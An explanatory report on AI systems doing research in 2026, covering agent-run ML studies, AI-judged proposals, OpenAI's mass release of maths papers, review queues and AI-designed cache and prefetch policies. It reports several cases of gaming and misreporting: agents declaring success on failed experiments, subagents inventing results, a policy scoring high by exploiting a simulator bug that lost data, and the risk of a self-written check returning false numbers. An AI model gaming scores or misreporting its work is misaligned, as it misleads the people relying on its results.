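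Knowing a limit can still save effort. Given the proof that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent for multiplying tables of numbers, researchers can look for improvements elsewhere, such as in the constant factor or the hardware. Refuting an assumption encourages new attempts instead. Many geometric problems, such as deciding whether three of n points in a plane lie on a line, looked hard only because 3SUM did. The new algorithms do not solve these problems any faster, but they remove a reason not to look for faster methods.

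### Two questions that needed judgement

Good machine learning papers rarely rest on a proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this more typical kind of research. They used two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference but not yet made public. They gave an AI agent the central question of each paper, without the paper itself, and one of the paper's authors graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The graders had also spent months on the same question, so they could notice faults that an ordinary reviewer might miss.

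The first question was whether people can measure and control a language model's "persona" by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A trait such as cheerfulness might correspond to a particular direction of change in the weights. If so, adding the directions for different traits might combine those traits. The agent had to find a method for shifting traits, show whether they could vary independently, and test their effect on a behaviour it had not trained directly.

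The second question was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy dropped but not when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new data and use some property specific to this type of model.

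Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, a further budget for graphics processors, its own computer and full access to the web. Each could delegate work to subagents, including a referee that saw only the finished paper, and could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing services. People repaired a fault in the agent software, extended the five-day deadline by a day and asked for a more readable final draft, but they gave no advice on either research question.

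The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, rented and debugged graphics processors, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. No agent got stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, though nine of the eleven collaborators Kirgis and colleagues asked before the runs had predicted that one would. Both graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

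The research went wrong at the first tests of those hypotheses. The persona agent had planned to spend about 42 hours on open exploration and compare three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. It had hoped to show that a trained trait would carry over to behaviours it had not trained, but dropped that claim after seeing no effect in one early test. Later, it compared its method with a rival under equal conditions, and the result overturned the main claim of its paper. With the extra day, it spent nine hours of computing on a new method, which also failed.

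David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who co-wrote the original persona paper, gave the agent's version 2 out of 6, a "reject". Its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) seemed hand-picked, and the results did not hold up when the agent extended the list to ten. Its main measure was also close to circular, because the agent trained the model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait in the output. Africa did find it interesting that a model could pick up the style of a misbehaving AI without becoming more likely to misbehave, contrary to what earlier work would suggest.

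The agent working on the alarm considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never tried another. Instead, it argued in a paper that the special features of these models could not help to detect harmful changes. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto scored the paper 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work, but objected that a few failures do not show that no signal can work. The agent had mostly used data that it had altered artificially. Nguyen also thought the alternative alarm it recommended was essentially a copy of existing methods.

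The referee subagents never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. But they listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agents responded by qualifying their claims, adding further checks and narrowing the topic. The resulting papers were honest but had little in them. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that their agents had hidden or distorted results, and the main agent caught all five cases in which a subagent had invented or misreported something. The agents that Trehan and Chopra had tested, by contrast, tended to declare success on failed experiments.

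Both agents also managed their time and money badly. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee had rejected the paper again. Both papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, despite instructions to respect it, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to find out whether the agent software or the model had caused the failures. This agent improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted naturally, but otherwise it failed in similar ways. It spent most of its $3,000 trying out different hypotheses, which left too little for a large enough experiment or a proper paper, and it ran out of money after just over two days.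 Its main result was again negative.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the same question in a different way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that several of the project's leaders are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed the second agent towards its negative claim. These problems might explain a borderline rejection, but the graders' specific criticisms are hard to blame on bias, especially since AI referees made many of the same ones. The greater limitation is that both companies have since released stronger models, which these experiments did not test.

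### Choosing between proposals

A smaller test isolates part of what went wrong. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their answers with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans, so people with relevant knowledge often disagree about such choices too.

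Guessing would score 50% on average. With only 92 pairs, a guesser would score between about 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best model's score is barely distinguishable from luck. The gap between the best model and the human estimate is less likely to be due to chance.

In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reported a rerun with three newer models. Two scored close to 50% and one somewhat below it. The sample is too small to show that the newer models have worse judgement than the older ones, or that the lowest-scoring model systematically prefers bad proposals. But the results give no sign of improvement, even though models got much better at mathematics over the same months.

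### Will judgement follow?

Some evidence suggests that research judgement will improve along with models' other abilities. In the pilot runs of Kirgis and colleagues, the same model without extended reasoning skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the graders, so more reasoning helped. The AI Scientist's papers also scored higher when Yamada and colleagues gave it newer language models. And the model that refuted the 3SUM assumption seemed to show good judgement when it attacked the assumption behind the cryptographic constructions instead of trying to improve the constructions.

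AI referees might also help improve the agents that do research. If referees can recognise weak research better than agents can avoid producing it, a company could have agents write many papers and train them to score higher with the referees. Kirgis and colleagues see signs in their results that AI is better at judging research than at producing it.

Nobody yet knows whether the referees in this plan can tell good research from bad. Both papers were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as competent. The referee subagents were also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright, and one outside service recommended accepting early drafts. The TASTE results add to the doubt, because the test requires a choice in every pair and the models barely beat guessing. The cryptography example is weaker evidence than it looks, because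 a proof could confirm that the new direction was right. In October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method for AI, and neither produced one that matched a recent human method.

Those who expect judgement to lag argue that a model learns mathematics or programming by making many attempts and quickly finding out which ones succeeded, but that research proposals offer no such feedback. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) notes that, unlike code, a proposal "has no directly verifiable reward". Carrying out every proposal would be expensive, and a good idea can still fail because someone programmed it badly. Expert opinion is also noisy. The paired NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. A model trained to please reviewers may also learn a style they like instead of how to produce better ideas.

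Liu and colleagues nevertheless built a training signal from the research that people went on to do. They used a language model to break published papers into parts, including the problem, the obstacle and the proposed solution, and collected 2.77 million of these breakdowns. In training, their system receives the problem and the obstacle from a machine-learning paper published in 2026 and writes its own proposal, with access only to older literature. Most of the reward depends equally on how good the proposal looks on its own, how closely it agrees with the human solution, and how much its citations overlap with those of the human paper. A small part is for following the rules of the task.

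The trained system scored 14.0% higher than the best of the other open-source research systems and 5.9% higher than Claude Opus 4.8, although it runs on a much smaller model. So there is a signal that models can learn from, but it is less clear what they learn. The judge that scored the proposals was Qwen3.6-27B, the same model the system is built on, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can favour their own kind of writing, though they also checked their measures against other judges and human annotations. A deeper problem is that they removed all experimental results from the human papers before training. The system therefore learns to propose what researchers would try next, whether or not it worked, and gets less credit for a good idea that nobody has pursued.

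Models therefore have some evidence from which to learn research judgement, contrary to the strongest form of the case against it. Researchers can follow up papers and repeat experiments, and a company that runs thousands of projects will have a record of which ones succeeded. But this evidence arrives slowly and is hard to interpret, whereas a proof checker gives immediate feedback that is almost never wrong, so research judgement will probably improve more slowly than theorem proving. The results from 2026 are consistent with this.

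How much the delay matters depends on the consequences of a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues concede that faster AI research may not need the kind of open-ended judgement they tested, because a company could make progress on narrower tasks with clear measures of success. But when each trial takes months and requires a new piece of hardware, someone has to reject most of the ideas before anyone builds them.

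## What happens when a company publishes its AI's papers

The closest real case to a company whose AI publishes its own research came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI had started training the model only on 28 August. On 21 September it reported, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems.

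### 722 manuscripts in one day

The papers cover the 372 problems, out of about 4,000, on which OpenAI reported progress. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model* that a single agent produced nearly every paper. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) write in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reports solving special cases of another 27%. Ninety of the problems are on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

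OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the premium version of the company's chatbot. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000, excluding failed attempts. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent about eleven times as much per result, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. That is still little compared with the salary of a mathematician who works on one such problem for years.

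Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the proof checker, reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. In about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, and seems to have published before all the formal proofs were ready. Differences in what counts as a formal proof may explain why Leech and colleagues give the share as 42%, rather than 45%, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives it as about a third.

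OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. An error rate based on the first few days would be unreliable, because readers had barely started on the papers. But the withdrawals show that an AI doing research this quickly can build on its own mistake before anyone else has read it.

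### What mathematicians asked for

OpenAI had taken advice before the release. It had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they formed an independent one instead, the nine-member Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The members are unpaid and have no power over any company. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that they signed nothing limiting what they may say in public.

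AGMAI drew on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians for *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. If companies do it anyway, the group asks them to publish significant results as soon as possible, in a repository that no AI company controls. Each result should come with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The company should also disclose how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. It should pay for the work of understanding the proofs, too.

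OpenAI followed part of this advice. It published the number of problems attempted and the average computing used per result, and promised to fund workshops and conferences. But it supplied prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results, and it used its own GitHub repository, though it said it was looking into community-run alternatives. It rejected the main request because, it said, testing internal models on mathematics helps it develop scientific tools faster, as quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

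Constantin reports that the advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of the work and warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) denied that the release advanced mathematics and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

These are partly objections about what mathematics is for. Someone who wants a faster computer may be content with an algorithm that nobody understands, if it works. The complaint about private models, however, directly concerns the pace of research, because readers of the October papers can use the theorems but cannot use the model that proved them to work on the next question.

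### What a published result does for everyone else

A published result can speed up everyone who reads it, not just the company that found it. Suppose that five companies each find a different way to cut the computing needed to train a model by 10%. If all five keep their methods secret, each can train 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as many models with the same amount of computing. If all five publish, and the methods work together, each can train 1/0.9⁵, or about 1.69, times as many. Secrecy also wastes effort, since several companies may work separately to discover the same thing.

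Readers can improve on a result as well as use it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a new way to place points on a plane so that very many pairs are the same distance apart. OpenAI asked several people to verify the proof, and one of them, the mathematician Will Sawin, had improved on the construction by the time Scientific American published *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

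One reason for a company to publish is to get this kind of outside checking. Papers also establish who was first, build the company's reputation and help it recruit researchers, many of whom want their work to be known. The company gives up almost nothing by publishing a theorem in pure mathematics, since no competitor can use it to sell a better product.

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Companies have since become more guarded about what they publish. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware and training method, and gave competition and safety as the reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

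Chip designers have long published their designs late. Google began using its first AI chip in its data centres in 2015, about two years before Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) described it in detail in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. A company may also need to file for a patent before it publishes, because in many countries an invention can't be patented once it has been published.

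The full extent of secrecy is unknown because outsiders cannot count results that companies never mention. From what is visible, companies publish what their AI finds about mathematics but withhold much of what would help a competitor build the same AI. A computer company with its own research AI would probably do the same. It might publish a general theorem about memory systems at once, an idea for a processor after the product had gone on sale, and an improvement to the AI itself late or never. If so, the results that most directly speed up further research would spread most slowly.

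Brief secrecy can also be useful. For example, two outside specialists simplified and extended the 3SUM algorithm before anyone published it.

### The queue for checking

A published result helps nobody until someone trusts it enough to use it, and checking has a limited capacity. If reviewers can check μ papers a week and λ papers arrive, the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and random checking times, gives

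average time until a paper is checked = 1 / (μ − λ) weeks

If a system can process ten papers a week and eight arrive, a paper takes half a week on average to get through. With nine arriving it takes a week, and with 9.9 it takes ten weeks. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two papers a week, and after a year about a hundred are waiting. A system that seemed to work well can therefore fail after a modest increase in submissions.

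In a real queue, reviewers can read the most promising papers first, which keeps the best results from being delayed if they're recognisable from the abstract. Authors can also use a result before anyone has reviewed it, at their own risk.

Reviewers were already under strain before the models of 2026. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. In November 2025, Nature reported that Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, had screened about 19,500 submissions to ICLR 2026. The company classed about 1% of the papers and 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-written. Such detectors make mistakes, and the figures are a year old, but they suggest that reviewers used AI to write entire reviews far more often than authors used it to write entire papers.

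OpenAI's release added 722 manuscripts in a day. If a specialist needed a month to referee each one, the whole set would take 60 years of work. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) notes that this work falls to mathematicians outside the company, while the company pays for the computing.

Proof checkers shorten the queue because people have to check only the formal statement, not every step. That statement can still be wrong, and Xena gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that mistakenly allows zero. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If zero is allowed, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as properly written, but nobody could prove it. An accidentally weakened statement is more dangerous, because it may be provable without being the theorem the paper announces.

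For some theorems, this check is long. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Running the proof can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check them. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

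Writing formal proofs, at least, is getting much faster. In September, a group of agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Quanta Magazine reports that by 9 November Anthropic could do the same in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. AI can therefore clear part of the backlog of proofs that people never formally checked, as well as the backlog it creates.

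Lean experts nevertheless advise against rushing. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but expect that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage. Companies still publish more than they formalise. On 4 December OpenAI posted six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard sphere, even for calculus. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one exception, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers go further and argue that there are infinitely many exceptions.

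Proof checkers can't review most papers on computer design. A reviewer has to judge whether the simulator was realistic and the comparison fair, and may have to rerun the experiments. These papers are also easy for an AI to produce, so the queue for review is likely to be longest in fields like this, where machines help least with checking. A company can avoid the public queue by testing its AI's ideas itself, but its own engineers then have to do the reviewing.

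### Who counts as the author

Most journals would not accept an AI as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many of them follow, stated in 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The committee requires authors who use AI to disclose it and to answer for the whole paper. ICLR's policy for 2026 also required authors to disclose their use of language models, and it allowed the conference to reject a paper if its authors hid extensive use. Agents4Science was a rare exception, with AI first authors.

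These rules fit a researcher who uses AI as an assistant, but they fit badly when nobody at the company understands the proof. AGMAI describes the traditional norm as requiring authors to understand their argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The group therefore recommends that a paper go to a journal in the normal way if a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it. Otherwise, it recommends that the company deposit the paper in a repository, state how much of it has a formal proof, and help others to understand it.

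Under such rules, a company could still publish everything its AI wrote, but only the papers that a person had mastered would reach the journals. The number of people willing to do that work, rather than the AI's speed, would then limit how many peer-reviewed papers the company could produce.

### Two disputes over credit

Researchers who use a company's AI may end up competing with that company. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million award. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth.

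The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with a great deal of help from AI, that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force.

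The other dispute is in biology. Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

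Similar results do not prove copying, because two groups with the same literature and similar tools may well reach the same idea. Outsiders cannot verify the companies' denials without inspecting their records. The best evidence would be dated logs showing what was in the model's training data, what people asked it to do and what they already knew. Publishing the prompts, as AGMAI recommends, would provide part of that evidence.

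Even an unfounded suspicion can change how researchers behave. Some may publish earlier to protect their claim, which would help everyone else. Others may stop showing unfinished work to an AI, or to colleagues at a company that owns one. Chip designers have particular reason to be cautious, because a design they discuss with an AI may be very valuable to the AI's owner long before the chip goes on sale.

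## AI research on computer architecture

Computer architecture falls between mathematics, where a program can verify a result, and open-ended research, where an expert has to judge it. A simulator can estimate how fast a processor would run, which gives an AI a score to improve, but no program can prove that the processor is well designed. In 2026 several teams had AI systems design parts of a processor using such scores. The systems beat the best human designs, mostly by small margins, and one computer architect concluded that purely human research in the field would soon be obsolete.

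### How architects test an idea

Architects can't build a chip for every idea, so they write a simulator, a program that imitates the proposed processor. Many simulators step through a trace, which is a recording of the instructions a real program executed and the memory addresses it used. The simulator works out how long each instruction would wait for its data and counts the clock cycles. The usual measure of speed is instructions per cycle (IPC). If an idea raises IPC from 1.00 to 1.02 at the same clock speed, the program runs 2% faster.

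Much of a processor's waiting is for data from memory. A fetch from main memory can take hundreds of cycles, so processors keep copies of some data in caches, which are small, fast memories close to the working units. Many processors have three levels of cache, and the last is the largest and slowest. When a cache is full, a rule called the cache replacement policy determines which data is removed to make room for new data.

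A simple and common rule, least recently used (LRU), removes the item the program has gone longest without using. Suppose a cache has room for two items and a program reads A, B and C in turn, three times over. LRU always removes the item the program needs next, so all nine reads go to main memory. The best possible rule, which the computer scientist Laszlo Belady studied in 1966, removes the item whose next use is furthest in the future. Under this rule, three of the nine reads can be served from the cache.

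Belady's rule depends on future memory accesses, which a real processor can only predict. Mockingjay, a 2022 policy, uses the past behaviour of the instruction that fetched an item to predict when the program will next use that item. It performed better than any other known policy on the standard tests when AI systems began working on the problem.

### ArchAgent

In February 2026, Gupta, Jain and colleagues from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, presented *ArchAgent*, which describes a system that designs such policies automatically. The system connects AlphaEvolve, Google's evolutionary coding agent, to ChampSim, a simulator that many academic architects use.

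The prompt tells two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models to act as expert computer architects and win the Cache Replacement Championship, a contest last held in 2017. It describes the simulator, the test programs and earlier policies, and it allows the new policy 48 kilobytes for its own records. It also warns the models to respect this limit honestly or face disqualification. The system assembles each prompt from randomly chosen parts and varies the wording so that the models don't keep proposing the same thing.

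The team first gave the models simple policies such as LRU as starting code, but switched to Mockingjay because the search progressed faster from it. The models could rewrite the policy's logic as well as adjust its numbers.

ArchAgent runs each new policy in ChampSim. The contest's full test covers a billion instructions of each program, which can take more than 12 hours on a fast server. Tests of a four-core processor often take two to four days. During the search, the team therefore shortened the tests to an hour or less each and ran many in parallel. Running tests in parallel covers more designs at once, but an improvement that builds on an earlier one still has to wait for the earlier test. In 18 days, a chain of such improvements can have at most 432 steps if each test takes an hour, and 36 if each takes 12 hours.

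The search scores each policy by its average speed-up over LRU across all the test programs, with a penalty for very long code, and uses the scores to choose which policies to build on. At the end, the team retested the best policy with longer runs and checked by hand that engineers could realistically build it.

The best results, with the processor also fetching some data in advance, were these:

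| Test programs | Length of search | Previous best policy | Its gain over LRU | ArchAgent's gain over LRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC 2006, one core | 18 days | Mockingjay | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Google workloads, four cores | 2 days | SHiP | 2.9% | 8.2% |

Policy31, the new cache policy, improved on Mockingjay by 0.9% on SPEC 2006, a standard collection of programs that architects have studied for years. Earlier record holders typically gained 1% to 3%, and each took several researchers months of work. Most of Policy31's gain came from two additions. One counts how often the program has used each item and keeps frequently used items longer. The other makes the cache admit less new data when it already lacks much of the data the program requests.

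The Google workloads are recordings of programs from the company's data centres. Here the gain over the previous best policy was 5.3 percentage points, but the earlier policies were weaker on these programs. Mockingjay did 9.5% worse than plain LRU, so the best earlier policy was SHiP, an older design. ArchAgent discarded most of Mockingjay and arrived at a policy close to SHiP, with two improvements. The new policy labels its records so that different instructions don't get mixed up, and it learns each time the program looks for an item instead of waiting until the item leaves the cache. The larger gain may therefore reflect how little attention these programs had received more than the difficulty of the invention. It is still useful to a company that runs such programs on a vast scale.

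Both results still need to be tested on programs that the search never tried. Gupta and colleagues took their final measurements from longer runs of the same programs that had guided the search, so they showed only that the policies still worked over a longer stretch of each program.

### How much faster than people?

Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent achieved its gain on SPEC 2006 three to five times as fast as people would have. They asked the creators of earlier policies how long development had taken, excluding time spent writing papers, and compared the improvement per day.

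Such estimates are rough, and the 18 days cover only the search, not the work of building ArchAgent or the later analysis of why Policy31 was better. Most of the building only has to be done once, however, so the advantage should grow as the team applies the system to more problems. The two-day search on the Google workloads is an early sign of this.

The search ran without human intervention, but people chose the problem, the test programs, the score and the limits beforehand. They also supplied the previous best policy as starting code, and Akanksha Jain, one of Mockingjay's designers, was on the team. Afterwards, they had to check the final design themselves, because ChampSim doesn't estimate a circuit's area or maximum clock speed. ArchAgent did most of the second of the four jobs in a research project and, using a score that people had defined, part of the third.

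Policy31 contains 13 numbers, such as thresholds and bonuses, that a chip could leave adjustable after manufacture. In less than eight days, ArchAgent tuned them separately for each SPEC program and gained another 1.5%. The gain would probably be smaller in everyday use, because the search and the final measurement used the same runs. But if chips had more such settings, an AI could improve machines that customers already own, without waiting for new chips to be made.

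### The policy that lost data

An earlier ArchAgent design, Policy12, appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%, several times the margin of Policy31, but it would have destroyed the user's data on a real chip.

When a program changes a piece of data, the new value eventually has to reach main memory. ChampSim has no proper way for that value to skip the last cache. If a policy tells it to skip the cache anyway, the value disappears. It then takes up no room in the cache and causes no traffic to main memory, so the simulated processor looks faster. ChampSim's code has a check for this, but the compiler removes such checks from the fast version of the simulator, which the team needed.

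Nothing else in the simulator could reveal the error. ChampSim replays a recording of the program and never calculates its results, so the lost data did not produce a wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues call this a "simulator escape", and it resembles the loopholes that Eurisko found in its war game.

This can happen without any intent to cheat. When real improvements are about 1%, a bug that produces an apparent 3% gain will outrank all of them. A search that tries more designs is also more likely to run into such a bug.

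Ordinary measurement error can also mislead a search. Suppose a system tests 12,000 equally good designs in short simulations, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3%. The highest-scoring design will look about 1.2% better than it is, which is more than Policy31's gain over Mockingjay. A second test on different programs would reveal most of this error, but not a bug like the one in ChampSim, which would help the same policy every time. Finding such a bug takes a different simulator or a person who reads the code.

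Gupta and colleagues want simulators that are far faster and closer to real hardware. Simulators derived from RTL code, for example, could also supply figures for area, power and clock speed. In ordinary software, a more detailed simulation usually takes longer, but special hardware might help with both speed and accuracy.

### A harder problem and a smaller gain

In *ArchAgent v2*, Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) moved on to prefetching, which means fetching data before the program needs it. Prefetching the right data saves a long wait, but wrong guesses waste traffic to main memory and may push useful data out of the cache. The team wanted a separate prefetcher for each of three caches, but a change that helps one prefetcher can cancel the benefit of another. The original ArchAgent made little progress when it worked on all three at once.

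The new version improved the prefetcher for the first cache, froze it, and then did the same for the second and the third. It then adjusted all three together. It also rejected oversized designs before simulating them, using a short function that each candidate had to include to report its storage use. The AI wrote this function too, so it could have passed the check by making the function return a false number. To guard against this, the prompt included an instruction to be honest, other language models looked for discrepancies, and the team checked the winning design by hand.

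Within two months, the system produced a design that beat BertiGO, the human-designed winner of the 2026 Data Prefetching Championship, by 0.3% under the contest's rules. Unlike the first ArchAgent study, this comparison included programs that the search had not used, which makes the small gain more convincing.

The average combines a large gain with a loss. On a single core with a slow connection to memory, the AI's design was 4.6% faster than the contest's baseline, compared with 2.6% for BertiGO. With several cores, it was about 1.5% slower than BertiGO. Multi-core tests were too slow for most of the search, so the team had counted the slow-connection test twice as a substitute, because several cores also have to share a connection. The design's large gain on that test did not carry over to several cores.

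In the first stage, the system tried more than 12,000 prefetchers. About half gave no improvement, and some of these did not compile. The best score rose over time, but the average proposal stayed close to the baseline. Progress therefore came mostly from trying many designs and keeping the best, and much less from the models learning to make better proposals.

Gonzalez and colleagues concede that the winning prefetchers show "limited novelty" and describe language models as good at combining ideas. Dimitrios Skarlatos of Carnegie Mellon University reports the same from a similar system, Agentic Architect, in *Architecture & Systems are Changing* (2026), a post on the blog of SIGARCH, the computer architects' professional group. Agentic Architect slightly improved on Mockingjay and also produced prefetchers and branch predictors, which guess what a program will do next. Almost all the components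 were known techniques, but the rules that coordinated them were new. Skarlatos writes that a human architect still chooses the foundation that the system refines.

### Knowledge or search

An AI system that improves a processor might understand processors, or it might just be good at searching through possible designs. The difference matters because understanding could carry over to a new kind of chip and reduce the need for simulations, which are the slowest part of the work.

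*Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo, 2026) reports an experiment at Microsoft Research in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 designed an AI chip to speed up nine matrix multiplications. The agents set 15 features of the chip, such as the number of processing units and the size of each cache, within a fixed area of silicon. Some agents saw the real names of the features, while others saw only anonymous variables between 0 and 1 and unlabeled results. Both groups had the same possible designs and the same simulator. Some agents also had a critic, a second AI that commented on each round.

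The table gives the average running time of the best designs, in millionths of a second, and the average number of simulations per run:

| What the agent saw | Alone | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | 719 (58 simulations) | 744 (128 simulations) |
| Anonymous variables | 820 (194 simulations) | 781 (151 simulations) |

Without a critic, the agents that knew what the features meant found designs that were 12.3% faster than those found by agents that didn't, and they used 70% fewer simulations (58 instead of 194). Those simulations were quick, but if each one took 12 hours and they ran one after another, knowledge of architecture would shorten the search from 97 days to 29.

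Some of what the agents wrote in their notes also resembles an architect's reasoning. One agent decided the caches were larger than necessary and shrank them to make room for more working units, then dropped the idea when a memory-heavy task slowed by about 9%. The notes of an agent working with anonymous variables read like bookkeeping.

The critic reduced the advantage of knowledge by helping the agents with anonymous variables but not the others, whose results were slightly worse with it. Sharan and colleagues suggest that knowledge and criticism both help an agent decide where to look next, so one can partly replace the other. With only five or six runs of each kind, some of these differences could be due to chance. The problem may also have been too easy, since many different designs were almost equally good. The best design beat a simulated version of Nvidia's H200 chip by 5.4%, but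 only on these nine calculations, whereas the H200 has to do many other things.

Other tests suggest that agents still depend heavily on the simulator. In *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents as computer architects, performance fell most sharply when agents lost the simulator's feedback. In one test, they had the simulator's code but had to set up their own experiments. Most only read the code, changed the design and submitted it. OpenAI's Codex was the exception, because it could build small experiments and learn from the measurements. The agents also predicted their own designs' performance poorly, so it is risky to let a language model choose designs without simulating them.

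### The Gauntlet

Karthikeyan Sankaralingam, who works at Nvidia and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expects AI to take over much more of the field. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) compares the field's position with that of chess and Go when AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, surpassed all earlier players.

Sankaralingam argues that for decades, better manufacturing made even mediocre designs faster. Now that manufacturing helps less, he says, most further gains must come from architecture, where people can consider only a tiny share of the possible designs. He gives the example of a simplified processor with 20 yes-or-no choices and 30 settings with ten values each, which allows 2^20 × 10^30 designs, or about 10^36. (He gives 10^39, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) A large company seriously explores perhaps 50 to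 100 fundamentally different designs per generation.

The size of the design space does not by itself give machines an advantage. A system that tested 10,000 designs a week would get through about half a million a year, which is also a negligible share of the 10^36 possible designs, so machines need some idea of where to look, just as people do.

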